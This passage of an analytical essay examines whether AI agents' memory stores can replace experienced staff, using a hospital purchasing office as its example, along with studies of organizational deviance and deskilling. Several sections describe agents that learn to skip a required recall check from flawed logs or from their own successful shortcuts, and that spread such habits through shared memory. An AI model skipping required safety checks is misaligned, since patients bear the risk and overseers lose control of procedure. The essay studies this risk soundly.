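Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LongMemEval-V2*, tested more directly whether memory makes an agent an "experienced colleague". They divided experience into five abilities:

- remembering where things are and what each page looks like
- knowing how an action changes the system
- knowing the steps of common tasks
- knowing the recurring problems, or "gotchas"
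- noticing when an assumption that is true elsewhere is wrong here

The 451 questions concern customized websites, including an online shop and ServiceNow, a system that companies use to handle internal requests. Wu and colleagues kept records of agents' earlier attempts to work on these sites, about half of them successful. A memory system read either 100 or about 500 of these records, up to 115 million tokens. For each question, it passed at most 200,000 tokens of evidence to a small fixed model, Qwen3.5-9B, which answered. Without the records, the best of the leading models tested answered only 14.1 percent of the questions correctly, so general knowledge was little help.

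The table averages the results for the shorter and longer histories.

| Memory system | All questions | Gotchas | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 13.8% | none |
| Search over pieces of the records, plus notes | 48.5% | 36.2% | under 1 second |
| AgentRunbook-R, which searches separate stores of pages, events and notes | 57.8% | 32.8% | 26 seconds |
| Codex, a coding agent that searches the records as files | 69.3% | 55.2% | 182 seconds |
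| AgentRunbook-C, a coding agent with extra instructions and tools | 72.5% | 46.6% | 124 seconds |

Wu and colleagues designed both versions of AgentRunbook. The most accurate systems read the original records, much as a careful newcomer might read old files, and take two or three minutes per question, while an experienced colleague would usually answer at once.

Gotcha questions, in which an inexperienced worker sends a screenshot and describes a problem, were the weak point. Judging by the scores, there were only about 29 of them, so Codex and AgentRunbook-C differed by just two or three answers in each run. But even a coding agent that received exactly the right records answered only 51.7 percent of the gotcha questions correctly, compared with 89.7 percent of all questions. Finding the right record was therefore only part of the difficulty, because the system also had to recognize the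 problem in it.

The benchmark tests whether a memory system can supply the answer to a question, which takes less than doing the job. The records also contain no conversations with colleagues, so a system could do well and still have no information about why the surgical wards dislike confirmation emails.

### Remembering facts and learning lessons

*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several memory systems with the same newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table shows some of the results. The household and science columns come from simulations in which an agent can improve with practice, and the last column comes from questions about long past conversations.

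| System | Household tasks | Science tasks | Past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 78.4% | 66.9% | not listed |
| ReasoningBank | 85.1% | 66.9% | 18.3% |
| ACE | 97.8% | 91.9% | 22.5% |
| mem0, which stores facts from conversations | 87.3% | 58.6% | 58.0% |
| Hippocam | 97.8% | 81.9% | 77.6% |

ACE improved very well with practice but recalled conversations poorly, probably because its playbook keeps lessons and drops most details. The pattern with mem0 was closer to the opposite, and its science results were worse than those with no added memory. A buyer needs both kinds of memory, because she has to know that the usual firm stops taking orders at noon on Fridays and remember that on Tuesday she promised Ward 6 a delivery.

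Zeng and colleagues built Hippocam, which shortens each finished piece of work to its results and lessons. It condenses older work repeatedly, so details the agent doesn't use gradually drop out of its context window. The originals stay in storage, and the agent can open them when a summary isn't enough, which is a sensible way to deal with lost detail. But Zeng and colleagues ran the comparison with rival systems themselves and adapted some of those systems to the tests, so somebody else should repeat it.

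The longest run of this kind involved one agent and no comparison group. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Salesforce that spent ten days reproducing a published machine learning result. Its context was reset 47 times, and each time it resumed from its files. At one point a helper agent stopped while the job it was watching was still running. A rule against this was added to every helper's instructions, but another helper did the same thing. The rule then became an automatic check that prevented helpers from stopping early, and the problem did not return. Nijkamp and colleagues call this accumulation rather than learning.

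### Would the store replace the veteran?

A memory store has the same advantages over a veteran buyer as any shared file. Every copy of the agent can use it, the hospital can read it, and it remains when she retires. It also builds up records of rare events faster. If each of the hospital's twelve departments has a glove recall once every three years, a buyer who serves one department handles one recall in that time, while an agent that serves all of them handles twelve.

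People also seem to get most of the benefit of experience early. If so, an agent doesn't need the equivalent of ten years' experience to catch up on routine work. The customer support assistant, for example, made up for several months on the job.

The weaknesses are mostly in the later steps of the loop. Suppose the software deletes an entry once it has misled the agent more often than it has helped, and the rule about Friday orders has helped 40 times and never misled the agent. If the usual firm starts taking orders until three o'clock, the rule could cause 41 unnecessary purchases from the backup firm before the software removes it. Counting only recent results would help, and so would letting a buyer delete an entry immediately. But a buyer may not notice the problem, because the gloves still arrive and the only sign is a higher price.

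An agent can also fail to find a note that nobody deleted, because newer entries rank above it in the search. The survey calls this functional forgetting. A lesson about the yearly audit is particularly vulnerable because the agent rarely needs it. A model can also drop the condition that made a note true when it shortens the note. If "use the backup firm after noon on Fridays" becomes "use the backup firm for gloves", the agent will overpay all week.

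When a model misjudges whether an agent's attempt succeeded, the agent learns the wrong lesson. Suppose 70 percent of the agent's attempts succeed, and the model judges both successes and failures correctly 85 percent of the time. About 7 percent of the attempts it calls successes will really be failures. But 29 percent of the attempts it calls failures will really be successes (0.105 ÷ 0.36), and the resulting warnings would tell the agent to avoid something that worked. Wrong advice was also one reason why agents' self-written skills backfired in *SkillsBench*.

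Most offices also give worse feedback than the benchmarks do. A benchmark can check whether a bank database is in the correct state, but a hospital ward that receives the wrong gloves may borrow some from next door without reporting the error. Staff may give feedback weeks later, or blame the agent for a supplier's mistake. Benchmarks also let agents repeat tasks. ACE could go through its training tasks up to five times, whereas an unusual hospital order may never come up again in the same form.

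Memory therefore looks like a good substitute for experience with recurring situations that have clear results, but it is a poor one for judgment about situations that differ each time. It also covers only the agent's side of a working relationship. The surgeons' patients did better where the surgeon and the staff had worked together, and an agent's file about the staff does not make the staff familiar with the agent.

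### Why shared memory needs boundaries

A lesson that is correct in one department can be wrong in another. The surgical wards' rule against confirmation emails, for example, would be wrong for the pharmacy. If lessons from every department go into one store, each needs a label that limits where it applies, and the search has to filter by that label.

Lessons can also reveal confidential information from their sources. Suppose an agent helps the head of purchasing with a confidential plan to replace the glove supplier, and saves the lesson "Do not sign glove contracts that run past March." A buyer who sees the lesson can guess the plan, even though the lesson doesn't mention it. Limiting access to the original document would not prevent this. A safe rule is to give each lesson the strictest permissions of any document or conversation it came from, though this would hide some useful lessons.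 Team Agent's users found that even insiders don't always know which information to keep within a team.

Tablan and colleagues' system divides memory into separate domains, each with its own access rules. Many other systems avoid leaks by not sharing memory. In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compared ten memory systems with their own and listed five as limited to a single user, two to a single agent and one to a single project. Private memory prevents most leaks, but a buyer's lessons stay with her agent and may not help her successor. Zhu and Wu list only their own system, which they developed commercially, as shared across an organization, so the comparison is partly an advertisement.

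Their comparison is more useful on where memory entries come from. They report that one system overwrites old facts without keeping a history of the corrections, and that another deletes the original messages after processing them. Someone at the hospital may have to remove everything the agent learned from a mailbox it should never have read. That is possible only if every entry, including those a model wrote by combining others, records its source.

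A workable arrangement would give each department its own store and the hospital a common one. Lessons would start in the department's store and move to the common one only after a person confirmed that they applied elsewhere and contained nothing confidential. This would take staff time, but far less than checking every lesson.

### Training the model on local data

The hospital could instead train the model further on its own orders and messages, so that local practice becomes part of the weights. The agent would then not have to search for a lesson, and it might apply what it learned to cases that no note describes. According to the survey, this is most attractive for knowledge that is stable, well tested and frequently used. That might include the abbreviations in the buyers' order notes, but it would not include the glove firm's opening hours.

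Because training stores knowledge in the model's weights, it can damage general abilities. The survey cites evidence that even a successful change to one fact can weaken unrelated skills. Training can also turn a temporary instruction or the agent's own mistake into a lasting habit. Developers can reduce the damage by putting the new training into a small add-on and leaving the main weights alone. But the software then has to choose the right add-on for each task, and several add-ons may conflict when combined.

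Weights also have no separate entries that the hospital could label by department. If it trains a model on the surgeons' messages and then lets every department use it, no access rule can reliably keep what the model learned from those messages inside the surgical department. The hospital would also have to test quality and safety again after each round of training, and repeat the training whenever it moved to a new model. A store of notes can be carried over to the new model.

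Before paying for this, the hospital could compare a trained model without notes, the original model with notes, and a trained model with notes. The test orders should date from after the training data ends, and some should involve a supplier whose terms have changed since then. Those orders will show whether the trained model still uses the old terms, and whether a current note is enough to correct it.

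## Do agents pick up an organization's bad habits?

A model could learn bad habits from the buyers' orders. The office may no longer regard some of these habits as mistakes, so nobody would think to remove them from the records first.

### How a departure becomes the standard

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the growth of such habits the normalization of deviance. She studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 although engineers had warned about the cold weather. The shuttle broke apart soon after takeoff, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked past the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of a booster rocket.

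NASA had known about damage to the O-rings since the shuttle's second flight. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal. As the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to view the damage as an acceptable risk, in effect judging each flight against the safe ones before it.

Suppose engineers will accept 10 percent more damage than the worst they have already seen. No single decision looks reckless, but after ten such decisions they accept about 2.6 times the original damage (1.1^10).

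Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* argues that the same thing happened before NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, this time with insulating foam that struck it during launch. In both cases, staff followed the required procedures and believed this meant they had done everything possible for safety. Senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' own analysis, so the reviews confirmed earlier judgments instead of testing them. Vaughan worked backward from two disasters, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time, but the long history of both problems is well documented.

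### How newcomers join in

According to Vaughan, some newcomers adopt an organization's bad habits without question, while others object at first and then give in once they learn the reasoning behind them.

Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues (2022) interviewed 165 staff at three hospitals for *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*. One senior interviewee described a colleague who, on arrival, found the process for obtaining blood for transfusion looser than in his previous workplaces. After a while, the colleague accepted it as the way things worked there. This account is secondhand.

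Ashforth and Anand (2003), in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, explain how even serious wrongdoing can outlast the people who started it. Institutionalization makes the wrongdoing part of the routine, rationalization supplies excuses for it, and socialization teaches it to newcomers. Veterans befriend a newcomer and start her on minor acts. Once she has taken part, she has a reason to accept the group's excuses, and the next step seems smaller.

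Sometimes a newcomer takes up a bad practice without anyone having to persuade them. The University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* repeats Anand's example of a national pharmacy chain that lost money because Medicare, the American public health insurer, wrongly rejected a tenth of its claims. An official decided to submit every tenth claim twice. The practice continued after he left, and the clerk who entered the claims did not know why she was duplicating them.

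Imitation can also corrupt an organization's records. In *Moral neutralization*, a study of nurses in unethical workplaces, one nurse describes a role model with 15 years' experience who did not try to revive a patient in cardiac arrest. He shook the monitor's leads so that anyone who later read the printout would think he had attempted resuscitation, and the nurse learned to do the same.

The best evidence that trainers pass on their habits comes from the police. Adger, Ross and Sloan (2023), in *The Effect of Field Training Officers on Police Use of Force*, studied recruits whose pairing with senior officers was as good as random, so forceful recruits were not simply choosing forceful trainers. Northeastern University's *Police recruits learn a lot from their field training officers* reports that recruits whose trainers used force more often became similarly forceful, and that the effect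 seems to last. Force is sometimes justified, so this shows that recruits pick up their trainers' practices, whether good or bad.

An agent has no friendships at work to protect, and colleagues cannot shame it into joining in, so it is closer to the pharmacy clerk, who was taught the bad practice as an ordinary instruction. It could also pick up bad habits from flawed examples, records of violations that people tolerated, shortcuts of its own that happened to work, or other agents.

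### Copying flawed examples

Faults in unfinished code can mislead the models that complete it. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) changed an operator in unfinished programs, for example from plus to minus, and had models complete them. With one such potential bug, the model CodeGen-2B-mono passed fewer than half as many tests as it did without one. This shows that the model failed to compensate for the fault, which is slightly different from copying it.

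A model can also learn the fault in training. Public projects keep old versions of their code, so training data may include both a bug and its correction. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 completed code with the same bug that the project's developers had originally made.

These models are old, and current coding agents can run tests and correct their own work. The risk is greater where no test exists. If the hospital gives its agent ten past orders as examples and eight of them lack a required check, the agent gets no error message about the missing check.

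### What the agent learns from a skipped check

The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes memory systems that extract general rules from groups of similar past attempts. If most of the attempts include a bad habit, the rules will include it.

Suppose the hospital's procedure tells buyers to look up every medical product on a recall list before ordering it. The check takes four minutes, and the team usually skips it. Of the 1,000 orders in last year's log, 100 include the check. An agent could draw several conclusions from the log.

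| What the agent concludes | Checks on the next 1,000 orders |
|---|---|
| Buyers here don't check the recall list | 0 |
| Buyers check about one order in ten | About 100, chosen at random |
| Buyers check only certain products, such as implants | Only those products |
| The procedure is right and the log shows violations | 1,000 |

The first conclusion makes the habit worse, because an agent that always takes the most common step turns a 90 percent habit into a 100 percent one, and the hospital loses the few checks it still had. The third conclusion may be sensible if the 100 checked orders have something in common. But if they all came from one conscientious buyer, the log reflects her habits more than any difference between the products.

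Records of what happened after each order would not necessarily correct the agent. If one product in 1,000 is on the recall list, there is about a 90 percent chance that all 100 checks found nothing (0.999^100). The 900 unchecked orders probably included at most one recalled product, and if it injured a patient months later, nobody would write that in the purchasing log. The agent would see that the checks took 400 minutes and found nothing, and that skipping them caused no recorded problems.

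At $60 an hour, each check costs $4, so checking is worthwhile if ordering a recalled product would cost the hospital more than $4,000 on average ($4 ÷ 0.001). The log can't be used to determine whether the average is that high, because the cost falls on patients and other departments.

### Saving a shortcut that worked

An agent can also develop a bad habit of its own. Suppose the recall website is down, so the agent places an order without checking for recalls. The delivery arrives and nobody complains. A memory system that judges attempts by their results may record the order as a success, and the agent then retrieves the shorter procedure the next time it places a similar order.

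Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new task resembled one in an agent's memory, the more closely the agent's answer tended to resemble the stored answer. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored answer is good, but a bad answer leads to another bad answer, which the agent may then store.

Xiong and colleagues tested this with three agents. One queried patient records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under different rules for adding its own work to memory.

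| What the agent added to memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work that matched the correct answer closely enough | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing, though only slightly for network attacks. To test whether errors in memory were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. The agent that stored everything fell further and further behind this error-free version as errors spread from task to task.

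Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model. The strictest filter needed known correct answers, which offices rarely have. Using a language model's approval instead worked less well, and the driving agent did worse with it than with no new memories. Either kind of review would probably fail to catch an agent that skipped a recall check without consequences if the reviewer looked only at whether the right goods had arrived.

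Deleting the bad lesson may not stop the agent from learning it again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop called error reproduction. A faulty rule influences what the agent does, software records the result, and a model later infers the same rule from those records. If the hospital deletes the note "no recall check needed" but keeps the records of the 300 orders the agent placed under it, a model may write the same note again in different words.

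Wang and colleagues propose keeping records of past attempts but discarding any rule derived from them after a single use. Across three benchmarks and three models, this design had the highest average success rate in seven of nine comparisons. Storing rules alongside the records did worse than storing the records alone, also in seven of nine. These results support caution about saved rules, but we can't tell from success rates why a design failed. The evidence that earlier rules influence later ones is an association, and the proposed design still lets errors return through the records.

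### Following other agents

Agents that work together can settle on a practice that nobody chose for them. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes experiments in which pairs of simulated agents each picked a name from a list and scored points if they picked the same one. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups came to use one name. Groups also favored certain names when individual agents showed no such preference. A large enough minority of agents that always used a different name could overturn the convention.

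The names were arbitrary, so no convention was better than another. The experiments show that agents can converge without instructions, but not that they converge on unsafe shortcuts. Still, they suggest that the hospital can't predict how fifty copies of its purchasing agent will behave as a group by testing one copy. The copies could influence one another through messages or a shared memory store. If one copy saves a note that the recall check is optional, the other 49 may treat the note as established practice, much as the blood transfusion process looked established to the clinician. The minority result also applies in reverse, since a few agents that always perform the check might restore it.

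### What a fresh pair of eyes can find

An agent that doesn't share the office's habits could also expose them. If the hospital gives it the written procedure and the log, it can compare all 1,000 orders with the procedure and list the 900 without a recall check. A new buyer might notice the same gap, but reporting it would mean criticizing the people she works with.

Vaughan recommends that organizations bring in trained outside observers and replace them every year, before they come to share the insiders' assumptions. Forgetting between sessions makes agents poor colleagues in other ways, but here it lets an agent review the log afresh each time. An agent that does the purchasing itself and learns from it would not have this advantage, so the hospital should keep purchasing and review separate.

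A manager can also read the purchasing agent's saved rules, so she could find and delete "the recall check is optional". But the rule might instead be "confirm stock, then send the order". Nothing in it is false, and a reviewer could easily miss that it leaves out the recall check. She should compare the rules with the procedure line by line, or have someone from outside the team do it if she has skipped the check herself for years. If the habit is in the model's weights, the hospital has to look for it by testing the agent on new orders.

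Noticing a problem does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. People at NASA knew about the problems with the O-rings and the foam, and according to Vaughan, the agency had a pattern of disregarding outside experts.

### Which shortcuts are safe, and who decides

Some departures from procedure are useful, like the clerks' refunds for split gloves. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier studies, found that nurses justified workarounds when they thought patients would be safe, in emergencies, or when they knew the patient or could predict the doctor's response. These reasons are sensible, but the person who takes the shortcut also judges it, and may misjudge the risk as NASA's engineers did.

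It is safer to ask what a rule protects against and how anyone would find out if a shortcut around it failed. The hospital's wards phone in their orders and the buyers fill in the form afterwards, which is a different kind of rule-breaking from skipping the recall check.

| Question | Filling in the form afterwards | Skipping the recall check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule's purpose survive? | Yes, the hospital still gets its record | No, nothing else catches a recalled product |
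| Would a failure show up soon? | Yes, the ward calls when nothing arrives | Perhaps not for months |
| Who pays if it goes wrong? | Mostly the buyers, who have to sort it out | Patients |
| Is the comparison with the original standard? | Yes, every order still needs a form | No, buyers compare with last year's habit |

Neither the agent nor the buyers should make the final decision about the recall check. Skipping 900 checks saves the team 60 hours a year, which gives the head of purchasing a reason to think the check is unnecessary. After the Challenger disaster, NASA set up a new safety office, but Vaughan reports that the safety staff at its centers still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. The board that investigated the Columbia disaster therefore called for a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

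In the hospital, a patient safety officer outside the purchasing department could take this role. She should ask the buyers why they skip the check, because they may know that the list is out of date or that the supplier already screens its products. She could then enforce the rule, abolish it, or approve a written exception with a reason and a review date. If the buyers lack the time, the agent could check all 1,000 orders for them.

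Until she decides, the agent should perform the check and report that the log doesn't match the procedure. The report should name the step, not the buyers who skipped it. Most of the staff Dixon-Woods and colleagues interviewed found it easier to raise a problem about a system than one about a colleague's conduct. Buyers who expect the agent to report them may also start ticking the box without looking at the list.

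## What happens to human know-how when agents replace experienced staff?

The patient safety officer can ask the buyers why they skip the recall check only because the hospital still employs people who know the reason. Nearly every way of teaching an agent depends on experienced staff. Buyers write the context file, answer the agent's questions, correct its orders and notice when a saved rule is out of date.

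They can do this because they once did the work themselves. In her first weeks, the purchasing officer chased signatures and phoned wards, and so learned which "urgent" orders can wait. A hospital would probably give this kind of work to an agent first, because it is frequent, routine and easy to check. The agent would then depend on insiders while doing the work through which new staff used to become insiders.

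The shortage can take years to appear. Suppose the office has ten buyers, one leaves at the end of each year, and the hospital stops hiring because the agent handles more and more orders. The office needs three buyers to keep the agent's instructions correct, and a recruit needs three years to learn to do this. The office still has three buyers after seven years, but only two after eight. To avoid the shortage, the hospital would have to hire a recruit by the end of the fifth year, when the office still has five buyers and no obvious reason to add another.

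### When people leave

Organizations can lose know-how when people leave or when those who stay stop practicing. Economists call the combined loss organizational forgetting. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard found that aircraft production costs fit a model in which past experience loses value over time and only some of the experience with one generation of an aircraft carries over to the next. Cost per unit did not keep falling as total output grew, as it would have if learning were permanent.

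A factory's totals can't show whether its workers forgot or left. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two using records of ambulance runs to injured people in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005, which identified individual paramedics. In their model, a paramedic's experience in period *t* is

*e*(*t*) = *λ* × *e*(*t* − 1) + *φ*(*t*)

where *φ*(*t*) is the experience she gains in that period and *λ* is the share of her earlier experience that keeps its value. If she leaves, the company keeps only a share *γ* of that value.

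Suppose *λ* is 0.9 and *γ* is 0.7. If a paramedic has 100 units of experience, the company loses 10 if she stays and 30 if she leaves. Skill decay would have caused 10 of those 30 anyway, so her departure accounts for the other 20. These values are invented, but they match the main finding that turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting as skill decay did.

The ratio could be different in an office. Ambulance companies have to send the nearest crew, so they can't save the hardest cases for their best people, whereas the hospital can pass a difficult order to the one remaining buyer who understands it. But a buyer's work probably depends more on local knowledge than a paramedic's does, so each departure may do the hospital more harm.

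Economists also disagree about how much organizations forget. The Minneapolis Fed reports that Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski argue that a more detailed model of production can explain productivity declines that other researchers blamed on forgetting.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines an extreme case of lost know-how. Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons and their designers' recollections, MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense be uninvented. People who later tried to build them would be partly reinventing them instead of copying them.

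No country has run that experiment to the end, so this argument rests on history, though it fits Collins's finding that nobody built the laser from written sources alone. An archive may therefore be a poor substitute for a chain of people who each train their successors. The hospital's case is milder because other hospitals still train buyers. It could hire one, but she would lack the local knowledge.

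### When people stay but stop practicing

An agent might leave the experienced buyers in their jobs but take away most of their practice. *Physician Learning and Forgetting* (Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab, 2026) studied a similar interruption among US military doctors, whose assignment to combat deployments was close to random. In the first two months after surgeons returned, their patients' readmission rate rose by 48 percent, enough to raise a rate of 10 in 100 to nearly 15.

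The surgeons returned to their earlier performance within six months of resuming practice. Obstetricians performed more cesarean sections than before for up to nine months, which Fitzgerald and colleagues take as a sign that the gap in practice had changed the obstetricians' clinical judgment. Deployment may also affect doctors in other ways, such as through stress, so lack of practice may not explain the whole effect. The surgeons recovered by operating again, but a buyer can't regain skill through practice if the agent still handles the orders.

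A study of colonoscopies provides a more direct test of AI's effect. During a colonoscopy, a computer-aided detection system can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced the system. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

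*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such drop in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors in each study found what they were looking for.

| Doctors | Target | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
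|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | An adenoma | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Their later rate did not differ significantly from their first, so Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

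The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish study compared two periods without randomization, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the drop. The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a similar drop. Its results for the experienced doctors are consistent with a final rate of roughly 23 to 31 percent, and three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the system, so they may never have relied on it.

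Both studies concern a tool that helps a doctor who still does the examination. A buyer whose agent places the orders gets less practice than that doctor does.

### When trainees never get the practice

For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane studied how surgeons learn to operate with robots, through two years of observation at five sites and interviews at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, trainees learned well by taking on more and more of the operation. With a robot, they had little to do because, as Beane explained in an article for Robohub, it lets a single surgeon perform most of the procedure. He told UC Santa Barbara that trainees got a tenth to a twentieth as much practice.

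Only a minority of trainees became competent, and they did it by bending the rules. They specialized in robotic surgery early, at the expense of general training. They rehearsed outside the operating room, although their teachers valued practice on real operations. They also operated near the limit of their ability with less supervision than hospital policy required. Beane reports that the results included overspecialized surgeons and a shortage of experts.

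His fieldwork was mostly on one type of robot and on urology, so other specialties may have managed better. He also studied how people learn, which doesn't show how patients fared. But the trainees lost their practice even though the robot did not operate by itself and experienced surgeons were in the same building, because the surgeon no longer needed their help. In the purchasing office, one senior buyer with an agent could likewise clear the day's orders without a junior.

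In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They randomly split 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave everyone up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a programming library none of them had used before. One group could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

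The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, which Shen and Tamkin report as 17 percent. They did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise an agent. The group without AI probably did better on these questions because they had made more errors and had to fix them.

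Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code averaged 39 percent, while those who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent and took just two and a half minutes longer. These groups had four and seven members, and people chose their own approach, so the difference may reflect the people rather than the approach.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and more than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years. It measured their knowledge of a documented library immediately afterwards, which is codified knowledge, and did not require them to learn any unwritten norms. Shen and Tamkin expect greater losses with agents that do the whole task, but they did not test this.

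Other experiments have found that AI help can either harm or improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without AI. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. The review also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant modestly raised scores on a later test without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted at least a week, and the people who gained had mainly asked for explanations. People can therefore learn from AI, but a junior who must clear forty orders by noon has little reason to ask it for explanations.

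### Fewer young recruits

People who aren't hired for junior jobs can't learn from them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on whether AI has reduced junior hiring in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and ranked occupations by how much of their work a language model could affect.

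From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most affected by AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the affected occupations is therefore about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job losses.

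They attribute the gap mainly to reduced hiring, and only slightly to people leaving or losing their jobs. An office that stops recruiting keeps all its experienced people, so the loss of know-how isn't visible at first. They also find that young workers' employment declined in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. This is what one would expect if models replace what people learn from books but still depend on what people learn at work.

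AI is not the only possible cause. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in 2025. But the gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. It also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. According to SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

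Other objections are harder to answer. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education each occupation requires. Part of the gap opened before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap without claiming that AI caused it. The age pattern makes AI a plausible contributor, but the data can't show how much it contributed, or whether the young people who were not hired would have become good insiders.

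### Who learns from whom

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) uses an economic model to study how knowledge passes between generations. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice learns by working with one expert and ends up equally skilled. Each active expert employs several novices, and machines can do some of the novices' tasks.

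Automating novices' work can raise output now but lower the next generation's skill. Suppose four experts have skill levels of 10, 8, 6 and 4, and there are eight novices. Each expert needs four novices to produce anything, so the top two hire all eight. Novices reach the skill level of the expert they work for, so the next generation's average skill is 9. If a machine does half of the novices' work, each expert needs only two. All four experts can now produce, so output rises and every novice still has a job. But half of the novices learn from the weaker experts, and the next generation's average skill is 7.

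Ide shows that in such cases the economy can grow more slowly, and that people can be worse off overall when he counts future generations. Counting entry-level jobs would not reveal the problem. Automation can also have the opposite effect if it saves experts enough supervision time, because the best ones can then take on more novices in total and their skills spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go.

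The harm depends partly on Ide's assumption that novices have no savings and cannot borrow against what they will learn. They would gain from paying the best experts to teach them, but they can pay only by working for low wages, which Ide does not allow to fall below zero. Automation reduces how much they can pay this way because it makes their work less valuable.

Ide describes a 2025 paper in which Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo examine whether a single apprenticeship remains viable once AI arrives. Suppose a trainee buyer's routine work is worth $50,000 a year to a hospital. She earns $42,000, and teaching her takes $6,000 of a senior buyer's time, so the hospital gains $2,000. If an agent can do half of her work for almost nothing, her work is worth about $25,000, and the hospital loses $23,000 a year. It could treat the loss as an investment, but another hospital might hire her as soon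 as she was useful.

Ide also summarizes a 2026 model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which agents replace people's own effort to learn and so reduce the stock of public knowledge. In a 2026 model by Guido Friebel and colleagues, an AI shock leads firms to freeze hiring, and the balance between juniors and seniors then swings back and forth. These models show how such outcomes could follow from certain assumptions, but not how likely the outcomes are.

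### What an agent can preserve

Ide's result also assumes that novices can get an expert's tacit knowledge only by working with her. Supporters of agents can fairly object that some of that knowledge would be lost without agents. When a buyer retires, a hospital may no longer know why it dropped a glove supplier unless an agent has recorded her explanation.

In David and Brachet's terms, a good store of notes raises *γ*, the share of a leaver's experience that the organization keeps. If *γ* rose from 0.7 to 0.85 in the earlier example, the organization would lose 15 units with each departure instead of 30. An agent can also spread know-how while the people who have it still work there, as the customer support assistant did with the top workers' habits.

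This argument is strong for reasons, dates and exceptions that somebody can put in a sentence, but weaker for judgment that people could not write down. The store also does not update itself. When the surgical wards change their habits, somebody who deals with them has to notice. If only the agent deals with them, even a careful record will go out of date.

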